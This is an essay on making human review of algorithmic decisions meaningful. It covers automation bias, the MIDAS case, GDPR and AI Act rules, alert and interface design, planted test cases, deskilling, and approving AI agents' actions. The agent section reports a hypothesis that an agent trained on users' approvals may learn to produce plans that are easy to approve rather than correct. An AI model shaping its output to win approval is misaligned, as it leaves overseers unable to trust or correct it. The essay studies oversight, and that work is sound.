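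A case in Michigan supports part of this. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud. MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody answered, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

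The reviewers may have done better than those figures suggest. Suppose they saw the same mix of cases and kept every correct accusation. Out of 100 accusations, seven would be correct and 93 false. If 44% of the accusations they upheld were wrong, they upheld only five or six of the false ones and cleared about 94%. This is only an illustration, since they may have had easier cases, but it counts against the view that people can't do the task at all, as does the experience in Allegheny County. Green's other argument holds up better, because an agency could have pointed to its reviewers to defend a process that was still wrong about 44 of every 100 people it accused.

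Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public approves the system. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of the caseworker.

Some reasons to want a human decision also have little to do with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two arguments from dignity. On the strong version, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats him as an object, while a human decision shows him respect. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls this view "neo-Luddite". On the weaker version, the human decision-maker matters because of what she does for the person affected, such as hearing his circumstances, giving him reasons and letting him argue back.

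The strong version is hard to defend when a caseworker never opens the file, because her being human does nothing for the claimant. The weaker version survives Green's argument about ability, because a caseworker doesn't have to be more accurate than the system to listen when a man explains that he has left his wife and is using his brother's telephone. However, the weaker version gives more support to a right to reach someone who can change the decision, perhaps on appeal, than to a rule that someone must approve every decision.

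Green's worry about legitimacy remains. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, although how the data had been gathered mattered far more. If having a person involved makes decisions seem legitimate even when that person contributes nothing, an agency can win public trust by having someone approve the machine's output without scrutiny.

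### When a decision counts as automated

European law gives people a qualified right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. A person who has consented can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

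The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token human. Official guidelines from 2018 were meant to prevent this by requiring meaningful oversight. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice blocked another way to avoid the rule, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores and left the lending decisions to banks, so it could claim that it made no decisions. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract.

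The ruling mainly affected the agency that produced the score, although Chiodo and colleagues describe it as being about the lender's decision. An organisation can't escape Article 22 just by selling scores to someone else who issues the decision. It is less clear what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score probably does so, but a high rate of agreement is not conclusive. A court would also need to know what else the bank's staff considered.

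The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended Britain's version of the GDPR. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act also relaxes the old prohibition, so organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still cover sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the test may change without another Act.

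California's September 2026 law on firing by AI alone raises a similar question. If a manager confirms a system's recommended dismissal in ten seconds, whether the AI acted "alone" depends on how much a court expects the manager to do.

Other laws give organisations reasons to remove people. According to Crootof and colleagues, the US National Security Agency reportedly limited human review of the data it gathered because it reasoned that there was no "search" under the Constitution unless a person read the data. They also cite a claim that YouTube automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would have to do a more complicated and costly fair use analysis.

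### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how developers build systems as well as how organisations use them. Article 14 requires providers, the Act's word for developers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation of why it names only this one.

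The provider has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer has more control over its causes, which include workload, training and working environment. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must deal with the causes they control.

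Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning notice is not enough, though some providers may think it is. In Skitka's second experiment, training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, which supports their doubts. The Act's definition of automation bias also mentions only a system's output, and it isn't clear that the absence of an alert counts as output.

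The duty could also lead providers to encourage too much doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider can comply by urging overseers to question everything, while the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences when overseers reject correct outputs.

A claimant would find it hard to prove that automation bias had caused a decision, because a single mistake isn't enough to show it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for evidence such as time stamps showing how quickly overseers decided.

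Courts may also disagree with the overseer about what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider treats a hiring system as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result may have relied too much on the system, or may have judged that the numbers are too small to show unfairness, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

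Courts cannot enforce these duties yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as benefits, credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a European claimant who thinks a caseworker accepted an alert without checking it will have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

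## Designing the signal and the review step

To make oversight effective, a developer must decide what the screen shows, when the operator sees it and what she must do before she can act. Each choice rests on an assumption about how people judge. For example, adding an explanation to an alert assumes that the explanation will help people recognise when the alert is wrong. In terms of signal detection theory, a good design makes people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, rather than just more willing to accept or reject every output.

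### What the alert shows

Suppose the invented agency's screen shows "Fraud detected. Stop this payment." Nobody has detected fraud. A score has passed a threshold, and about 85 of every 100 claims with alerts are honest. A more accurate alert would read:

> This claim scored above our threshold for a check. Last year, about 15 in every 100 alerts turned out to be fraud. The score is based on a three-week-old bank account and a telephone number that also appears on another claim (linked here). It does not take into account tenancy records or anything the landlord has said. This alert is a good enough reason to telephone, but not to stop the payment.

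The share of past alerts that were correct helps a caseworker who assumes most alerts are right. She can check the list of data used so that she doesn't count the shared telephone number again when she finds it in the file, and the list of missing data to see where to find independent evidence. The last line reflects the agency's action thresholds, 4.8% for a call and 75% for a stop.

Some evidence supports leaving out the instruction to stop. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a 1992 experiment with a simulated engine fire, in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Of the pilots who used it, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. The article also cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when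 it only supports analysis, and when users get no case-by-case feedback about confidence.

Showing confidence isn't a reliable remedy, though. The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that it made no significant difference to how well people and systems performed together. One possible reason is that a confidence figure helps people choose between outputs only if it is higher for the correct ones. "15 in every 100" is the same on every alert, so it can make the caseworker more cautious in general but doesn't help her decide which alerts to doubt, as a calibrated probability for each claim could.

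A grade such as "low", "medium" or "high" is quicker to read than a probability, but people have to guess what the words mean. In the American opioid study, "high risk" meant a risk of 6.9%. An agency that prefers grades can print the observed rate beside each one.

The agency can update these figures only if it keeps recording how alerts turn out. It also has to choose which past alerts to count. Alerts about people who have recently left a partner are too rarely right to justify even a call, so the overall figure would mislead the caseworker about them.

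### Who judges first

An operator who sees the signal first may look for evidence that fits it. If she judges first, she can compare her own view with the signal. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both orders with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians, who had to diagnose a range of skin diseases. When the AI was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

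A trial with 70 American physicians gave a different impression. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had them diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

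The two results are compatible. The AI alone averaged 87% in the American trial, so physicians who moved towards its answers usually did better. Seeing the signal first seems to make people follow it more, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. An agency that has an accurate system and only wants the highest average score might therefore show the signal first. If it employs the caseworker to catch the system's errors, it should let her judge first, which also gives it a record of her judgment before the system influenced her.

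Having the operator judge first has a drawback if the system can read her answer, because the answer can influence the system's output. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. The physician's input sometimes influenced the model even when the researchers had told the model to disregard it. A physician could easily mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. The developer can prevent this by having the system produce its output before it receives the physician's answer.

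The invented caseworker's queue contains only claims with alerts, so hiding the alerts from her would achieve nothing. The agency would have to mix in claims without alerts, and adding one for every alert would double her 195 hours of work. But these claims would give the agency the comparison cases it needs to find out what the system misses.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, go further by keeping the human and AI judgements separate. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI each judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average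 of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The advantage comes from cases where the AI and the person disagreed. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong. People who received the AI's advice switched to the right answer in only 34% of these cases, while an independent tie-breaker chose it in 71%, a gain of about eight correct answers. In another 13 of every 100, the AI was wrong and the person was right. People kept their right answer in 80% of these cases, but tie-breakers chose it in only 47%, a loss of about four. The method therefore protects less against the AI's errors but makes more use of its correct answers.

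It also needs more staff, because a second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At the invented agency the share would be much higher, because a good caseworker would judge most of the 585 flagged claims honest and so disagree with the system. The simulated tie-breakers also didn't know they were settling a dispute, and people who know this may judge differently.

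### Making people stop and think

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the operator think. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". The agency could keep the "stop payment" button disabled until the caseworker types one innocent explanation for the alert.

Buçinca and colleagues brought forcing functions into research on AI advice with an influential experiment in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these functions have reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Outside a laboratory, staff who dislike a step can get around it by pasting the same sentence into the box every time.

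Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But it also describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, forcing functions are least effective for this group, even though its members most need the help.

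The type of task may also explain the failure. A forcing function gives the operator time and a reason to think, but no new evidence. A caseworker can use the pause to phone the landlord, but someone predicting violence from a written description may have no further information to look for.

### Why explanations persuade

An explanation is supposed to let the operator check the system's reasoning and reject bad outputs. Xu and colleagues tested this with members of the public, who each saw one of four displays. One showed only the prediction and the AI's confidence. The others added a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The AI was right about ten of the twelve images each person saw.

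| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Every explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, so they became worse at catching its mistakes. The written explanations still raised accuracy the most on average, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, written explanations would be better on average than the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

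Much of this happens because the language model was given a prediction and wrote reasons for it, even when the prediction was wrong. When the AI misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, which are a real warning sign. An explanation that would sound just as convincing if the prediction were wrong has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's confidence. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts even found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

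Physicians resisted wrong advice better, and they did best with the prediction alone. Some of this apparent resilience may come from the difficulty of their task. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Still, according to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a written explanation before forming their own view.

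Other experiments favour explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone, and the benefit didn't depend on their experience. However, when Berger and colleagues re-examined another dataset from expert dermatologists, they found that explanations added nothing to the AI's advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that deference to AI depends on conditions such as the user and the task, and is not an inevitable result of exposure.

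The effort of checking seems to be one such condition. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. At the agency, the explanation "the pattern of this claim is consistent with multiple applications" gives the caseworker nothing to check. A link to the other claim with the same telephone number lets her see in seconds whether it belongs to the man's brother.

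### A nudge for 72 physicians

A designer can also show people how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026 by Qazi and colleagues, tests this with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

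The light's colour depended on how confident three language models rated themselves in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was between that accuracy and 100%, and green only at 100%. Physicians who had the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, physicians given flawed advice scored 14 points lower than those given sound advice. The nudge may therefore recover a good part of such a loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

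Everyone in the nudge group saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so we can't tell from the trial which helped. The light seems more likely to have helped, since only it could indicate which recommendations to doubt.

The light is also a machine signal, and it can be wrong. One of the three models that set it was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the adviser. This overlap may have mattered little in the trial, because researchers had planted the errors and a model may easily detect a mistake it wouldn't have made. In ordinary use the errors are the adviser's own, and a model that would recommend a wrong diagnosis may also rate it highly. The researchers averaged the three models' ratings to reduce the effect of any one model's poor calibration, but the average will still be too high if all three are overconfident.

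Errors were also much more common in the trial than they should be in a hospital. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights are correct. If one in ten is wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 80 correct red lights and 180 false ones, so only 31% of red lights are correct. Physicians might then learn to ignore them, and the light would still not turn red for 20 of the wrong recommendations.

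### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can use its confidence to select which cases the operator sees, instead of showing her the confidence itself. In this approach, called *deferral*, the system decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. The standard rule for setting the threshold is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters.

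Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right, *e* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. If the system decides by itself, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*e*. If a person reviews the case and always gets it right, the cost is *r*. Passing the case on is therefore cheaper when *r* < (1 − *p*)*e*, or

*p* < 1 − *r*/*e*.

If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the system should send every case in which its confidence is below 0.9 for review. That threshold falls to 0.5 if a review costs half as much as an error.

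If reviewers get a share *q* of the cases they receive wrong, the line falls to 1 − *r*/*e* − *q*. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error and *q* is 5%, the line is at 0.85. The right value of *q* is the reviewers' error rate on the cases the system passes to them, which will often be harder than average. This form of Chow's rule assumes that all errors are equally bad, which isn't true at the invented agency.

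Chow's rule depends on calibration. Suppose the system assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 cases but is right in only 80% of them. Under the rule, it decides them all without review and makes 200 errors. Reviewing all 1,000 would have been only as bad as making 100 errors. An underconfident system wastes reviewers' time by sending them cases it would almost always have got right.

Overconfidence is harder to notice, because nobody reviews the cases in which the system is confidently wrong. If residents of a new shelter all give its office telephone number, the system may classify their claims as fraud with high confidence and decide them without human review. The agency can find such errors only by also sending reviewers a random sample of the confident cases.

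Reviewers might welcome deferral. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they concentrated on borderline cases, or on the kinds of mistake they had learned to expect from the AI. A system that defers can pick out the borderline cases for reviewers, but someone has to study its record to learn where it makes mistakes with high confidence.

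Developers can also train a system to defer to people in some cases. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 project in which Wilder and colleagues trained a model to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The training aimed to make the model most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and to teach it when to refer a case to them.

### Questions and reasons for doubt

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two further tools for decisions that allow some time. One is a *reflection machine*, which shows the operator questions about the system's output, such as why the system might have produced it, what else could explain the facts and what it may have missed. The caseworker might see a question about what she would expect to find in the file if the man had just left his wife. To answer, she has to defend her decision using the facts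 of this claim.

Jovchevski and colleagues think there is only a limited risk that people will defer to the reflection machine as well, because it produces questions rather than statements of fact. This argument is only partly convincing. One of their own examples is a machine that flags inconsistencies in the data, and it can flag them wrongly. Questions also direct attention, so a doctor who is shown one about a rare disease will probably think the disease more likely than before.

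They accept that required reflection can become routine, and suggest that questions that change with the operator's answers would be harder to answer mechanically. They cite research suggesting that such tools can strengthen critical thinking and give people a chance to avoid automation bias, but the evidence so far is thin and their case rests mainly on argument. The failure of the three forcing designs in psychiatry is a reason for caution, since reflection machines also rely on getting people to think harder.

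A *defeater* gives the operator a reason to doubt the output. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed building defeaters into systems, and they distinguish two kinds. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the data behind the output, such as a note that the telephone number belongs to a shelter's office. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as a council record showing that the man lives at the address on his form.

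Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias because they confront the operator with contrary evidence. For the invented agency, undercutting defeaters may be at least as useful, because the caseworker can collect contrary evidence herself by phoning the landlord but may have no way to discover that the shared number means nothing.

The article cites no trial of defeaters. The nearest evidence is the physicians' traffic light, since a red light works much like an undercutting defeater because it casts doubt on a recommendation without proposing another diagnosis. The main drawback of defeaters is clutter. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that operators who see too many may ignore them or treat them as a formality. The agency could show only facts that would change what the caseworker should do. A fact that lowers the probability of fraud from 15.4% to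 12% can stay off the screen, because she should telephone either way. If a fact lowers it to 3%, the screen should show it so that she can skip the call, which saves her time and spares an honest man.

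## Organising the work of review

A caseworker can't use even the best-designed screen properly if her queue is too long. The invented agency's system raises 585 alerts for every 10,000 claims. If she spends six minutes on each, instead of the 20 assumed earlier, she has time to read the file and make a short telephone call, but she needs 58.5 hours to review them all. If the agency gives her one eight-hour day, she has 49 seconds per alert, which may not be long enough even to reach the landlord by telephone.

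A reviewer who spends six minutes on each alert can check 80 in a day. The agency could raise the threshold until only 80 claims pass it. If half of those were fraudulent, she would find at most 40 of the 100 frauds, compared with 90 at the lower threshold, but she would trouble 40 honest people instead of 495.

The agency could instead hire more staff. Eight caseworkers could clear the whole queue in a day. The queue contains 90 frauds, so checking it takes 39 minutes of work per fraud. If a typical fraud costs more than 39 minutes of a caseworker's pay, the extra staff are worth hiring.

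The agency's remaining choice is a lesser action, such as a text message asking each claimant to confirm his address. The payment has to continue if he doesn't reply. Otherwise the agency would repeat the mistake of Michigan's MIDAS system, which treated unanswered questionnaires as grounds for taking people's money.

If the agency still gives one caseworker one day to review all 585 alerts, and payments can still be stopped as a result, the system is in effect making the decisions. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, and notes that the amount depends on the judgement they have to make. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether it shows an offence.

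### Telling review from routine approval

If only 15.4% of alerts are correct, a competent caseworker should reject about 85% of them and let those payments continue. Suppose the records show that she rejects 2% and upholds the other 573. Since the queue contains only 90 frauds, the agency can work out without reopening any files that at least 483 of the people whose payments she stopped are honest.

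How often operators should reject a system's alerts depends on how often the system is right. At the cheese factory, where 99.975% of alerts were correct, an operator who almost never rejected one was behaving sensibly. EDPS cites an outside audit of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the recommendations were right.

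The agency must also measure the accuracy of its alerts independently of the caseworker's decisions. If it counts an alert as correct whenever she upholds it, and she upholds 98% of alerts, the system will appear to be 98% accurate.

A plausible rejection rate doesn't show that she rejected the right alerts. If she rejected 495 at random, she would release about 76 of the 90 frauds and stop payments to about 76 honest people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest further signs of routine approval. Review times may fall while approval rates stay the same, or may not rise when cases get more complex. Reviewers may also stop asking for more information when the stakes are high.

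Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to manipulate it. A caseworker with a target of rejecting 85% of alerts could meet it without opening a file. The target would distort her decisions, much as the insurer's target for agreement with its estimates could distort the decisions of its staff.

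### Planting known errors

The agency can test review more directly by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airport security does this with *threat image projection*. At unpredictable moments, software adds a realistic but fictional threat to the X-ray images, then tells screeners whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends such exercises because people become less watchful when they rarely see an error, but it gives no figures for how well the exercises work.

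Suppose the agency plants 50 wrong alerts among a caseworker's cases and she catches 30, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. A colleague who caught 35 may be no better. Halving the interval would take 200 planted alerts, but a team of eight with 50 each would give a team average accurate to within about five percentage points. The tests are therefore better for checking how a team works than for ranking its members.

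A caseworker who rejected every alert would catch all 50 errors, so the agency also has to plant correct alerts to find out whether she can tell them from incorrect ones. Because planted claims have no landlord for her to phone unless a colleague plays the part, they mostly test how she reads a file.

Seeded tests cover only the errors somebody thought to plant. Nobody would have planted a claim with a shelter's telephone number before noticing that the system misread such claims. If a system rarely errs, planting errors also makes them more common than usual. People find a larger share of errors when errors are common, so their test results may overstate the share of real errors they catch.

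### Permission to disagree

A caseworker who recognises a wrong alert must also be free to reject it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. EDPS reports that advisers could officially override it, but had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and pursued supposed overpayments of benefits, were also meant to review its debt notices, but their targets rewarded them more for the number of notices issued than for accuracy.

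Managers should judge an override by the evidence the caseworker had at the time. Of every hundred flagged claims she pays after a landlord confirms the tenancy, three or four will be fraudulent. If managers reprimand her for those, she will learn to withhold payment on the legitimate claims too.

Written reasons let managers make that judgement, but requiring them only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the machine. If each note takes two minutes, rejecting all 495 false alerts would take her 16.5 hours of writing, while upholding them requires no writing. The agency would do better to require a full reason for every stopped payment, since the claimant will want that decision explained, and a single line for each rejected alert.

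People who are free to override a system won't necessarily do so fairly. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

### Feedback and appeals

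Reviewers also need to know what their decisions led to. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each tutor was supposed to read at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference.

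In the ninth week, the researchers added a filter for choosing conversations, which made the tutors' work less dull, and a page for sharing examples, which gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still didn't know whether their comments mattered, and Faas and colleagues concluded that interface design couldn't make up for the missing link between the comments and their effects. The comments led to only one change in the assistant.

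The study was small and looked at how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. The filter also has a drawback, because reviewers who choose the interesting cases leave the dull ones unread. Faas and colleagues heard similar requests for clear responsibilities, contact with other reviewers and a meaningful contribution in the earlier workshops on checking an AI's marking.

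Appeals can give the caseworker some feedback, and they give the man a way to get his rent money back. Someone other than the caseworker should decide the appeal, because she would be judging her own work. The appeals officer should also form a view of the file before reading her reasons, so that they don't influence that view.

Appeals won't reveal every mistake, because some honest claimants never appeal. The agency should therefore re-examine a random sample of the stops that nobody contested. It should also check some of the claims it paid, since a fraudster whose claim succeeded has no reason to appeal.

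### The EDPS recommendations

In its September 2025 paper, EDPS asks organisations to provide decent working conditions, adequate time, training and real authority. It also recommends ways to check the reviewers and the system together:

| Recommendation | At the invented agency |
|---|---|
| Train operators on examples of the system's failures | Recruits study honest claims that raised alerts, and learn what to do about them |
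| Commission regular outside audits | Auditors examine workload, the screen and how often caseworkers follow alerts |
| Review a representative sample where staff can't check everything | Staff investigate some claims of every kind, and more of the risky or uncertain ones |
| Have a second person check critical decisions | Another caseworker examines a claim before its payment stops |
| Collect feedback from the people affected | Claimants can report errors, and the agency tells them what it changed |

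A second caseworker can either confirm the first one's decision or judge the claim without seeing that decision. EDPS notes that the second method avoids bias from the first judgement. It costs more, but the agency would need it only for stopped payments, which should be a small share of the 585 alerts.

Reviewing only a sample of cases is cheaper, but it mostly helps future claimants. By the time a reviewer finds an error, the claimant may already have missed a rent payment. The EDPS also warns that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never get a correction.

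### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may lose the skill they need if a system does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help spot adenomas. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

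The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*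 (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone was the cause.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention on days without AI. A later Norwegian trial fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

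Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may fade once the AI is removed. Their own trial can't rule out a modest loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and practice during the trial may have hidden a decline. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but practice could explain that result too.

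The invented agency is more like the Polish centres, because its caseworkers use the system all the time. If their attention slips, it will have no chance to recover. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If caseworkers judged some claims unaided each month, the agency could also check whether their judgement was getting worse. Neither colonoscopy study tested people who learned the job with AI from the start.

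### Approving the steps of an AI agent

Review is harder when a system acts instead of producing a score. An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages, and may ask its user to approve some of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

One argument is that users who face one request for approval after another stop reading them closely. Because the AI agent does the work, users also get less practice and lose track of what it is doing, which makes them worse at judging the next request. If the developer then trains the agent on users' approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

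For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and used shortcuts such as treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct, even though tests catch only the errors they are designed to look for.

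The claim that attention fades has good support, going back to Bainbridge, but the claim that skills decline is less well supported. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and early studies, and the Norwegian trial is evidence against a lasting loss, at least in colonoscopy. Mitchell and colleagues also describe the training loop as a possibility they haven't shown to have occurred. Critics might add that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen.

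One proposed remedy is to let an agent take routine steps alone and save approval for decisions that need human judgement. If an agent asks for 300 approvals a day and each takes a minute to understand, the user spends five hours on them. If only ten important requests needed approval, she could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in half the time. Irreversible actions should be among the ten. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that burdensome oversight can defeat the purpose of using an agent, which is to have it work by itself.

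### When to remove the reviewer

Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argues that some medical systems should run without an expert reviewer. If a specialist has to check every result, only patients with access to a specialist can benefit. He therefore wants developers to test some systems for use without specialist review.

Suppose a system finds 85% of cases of an eye disease by itself and 92% with a specialist's help, but only 30% of patients live near a specialist. Assume the disease is equally common everywhere. If a specialist must check every result, the programme finds 28% of all cases. If the system runs alone only where there are no specialists, the programme finds 87%.

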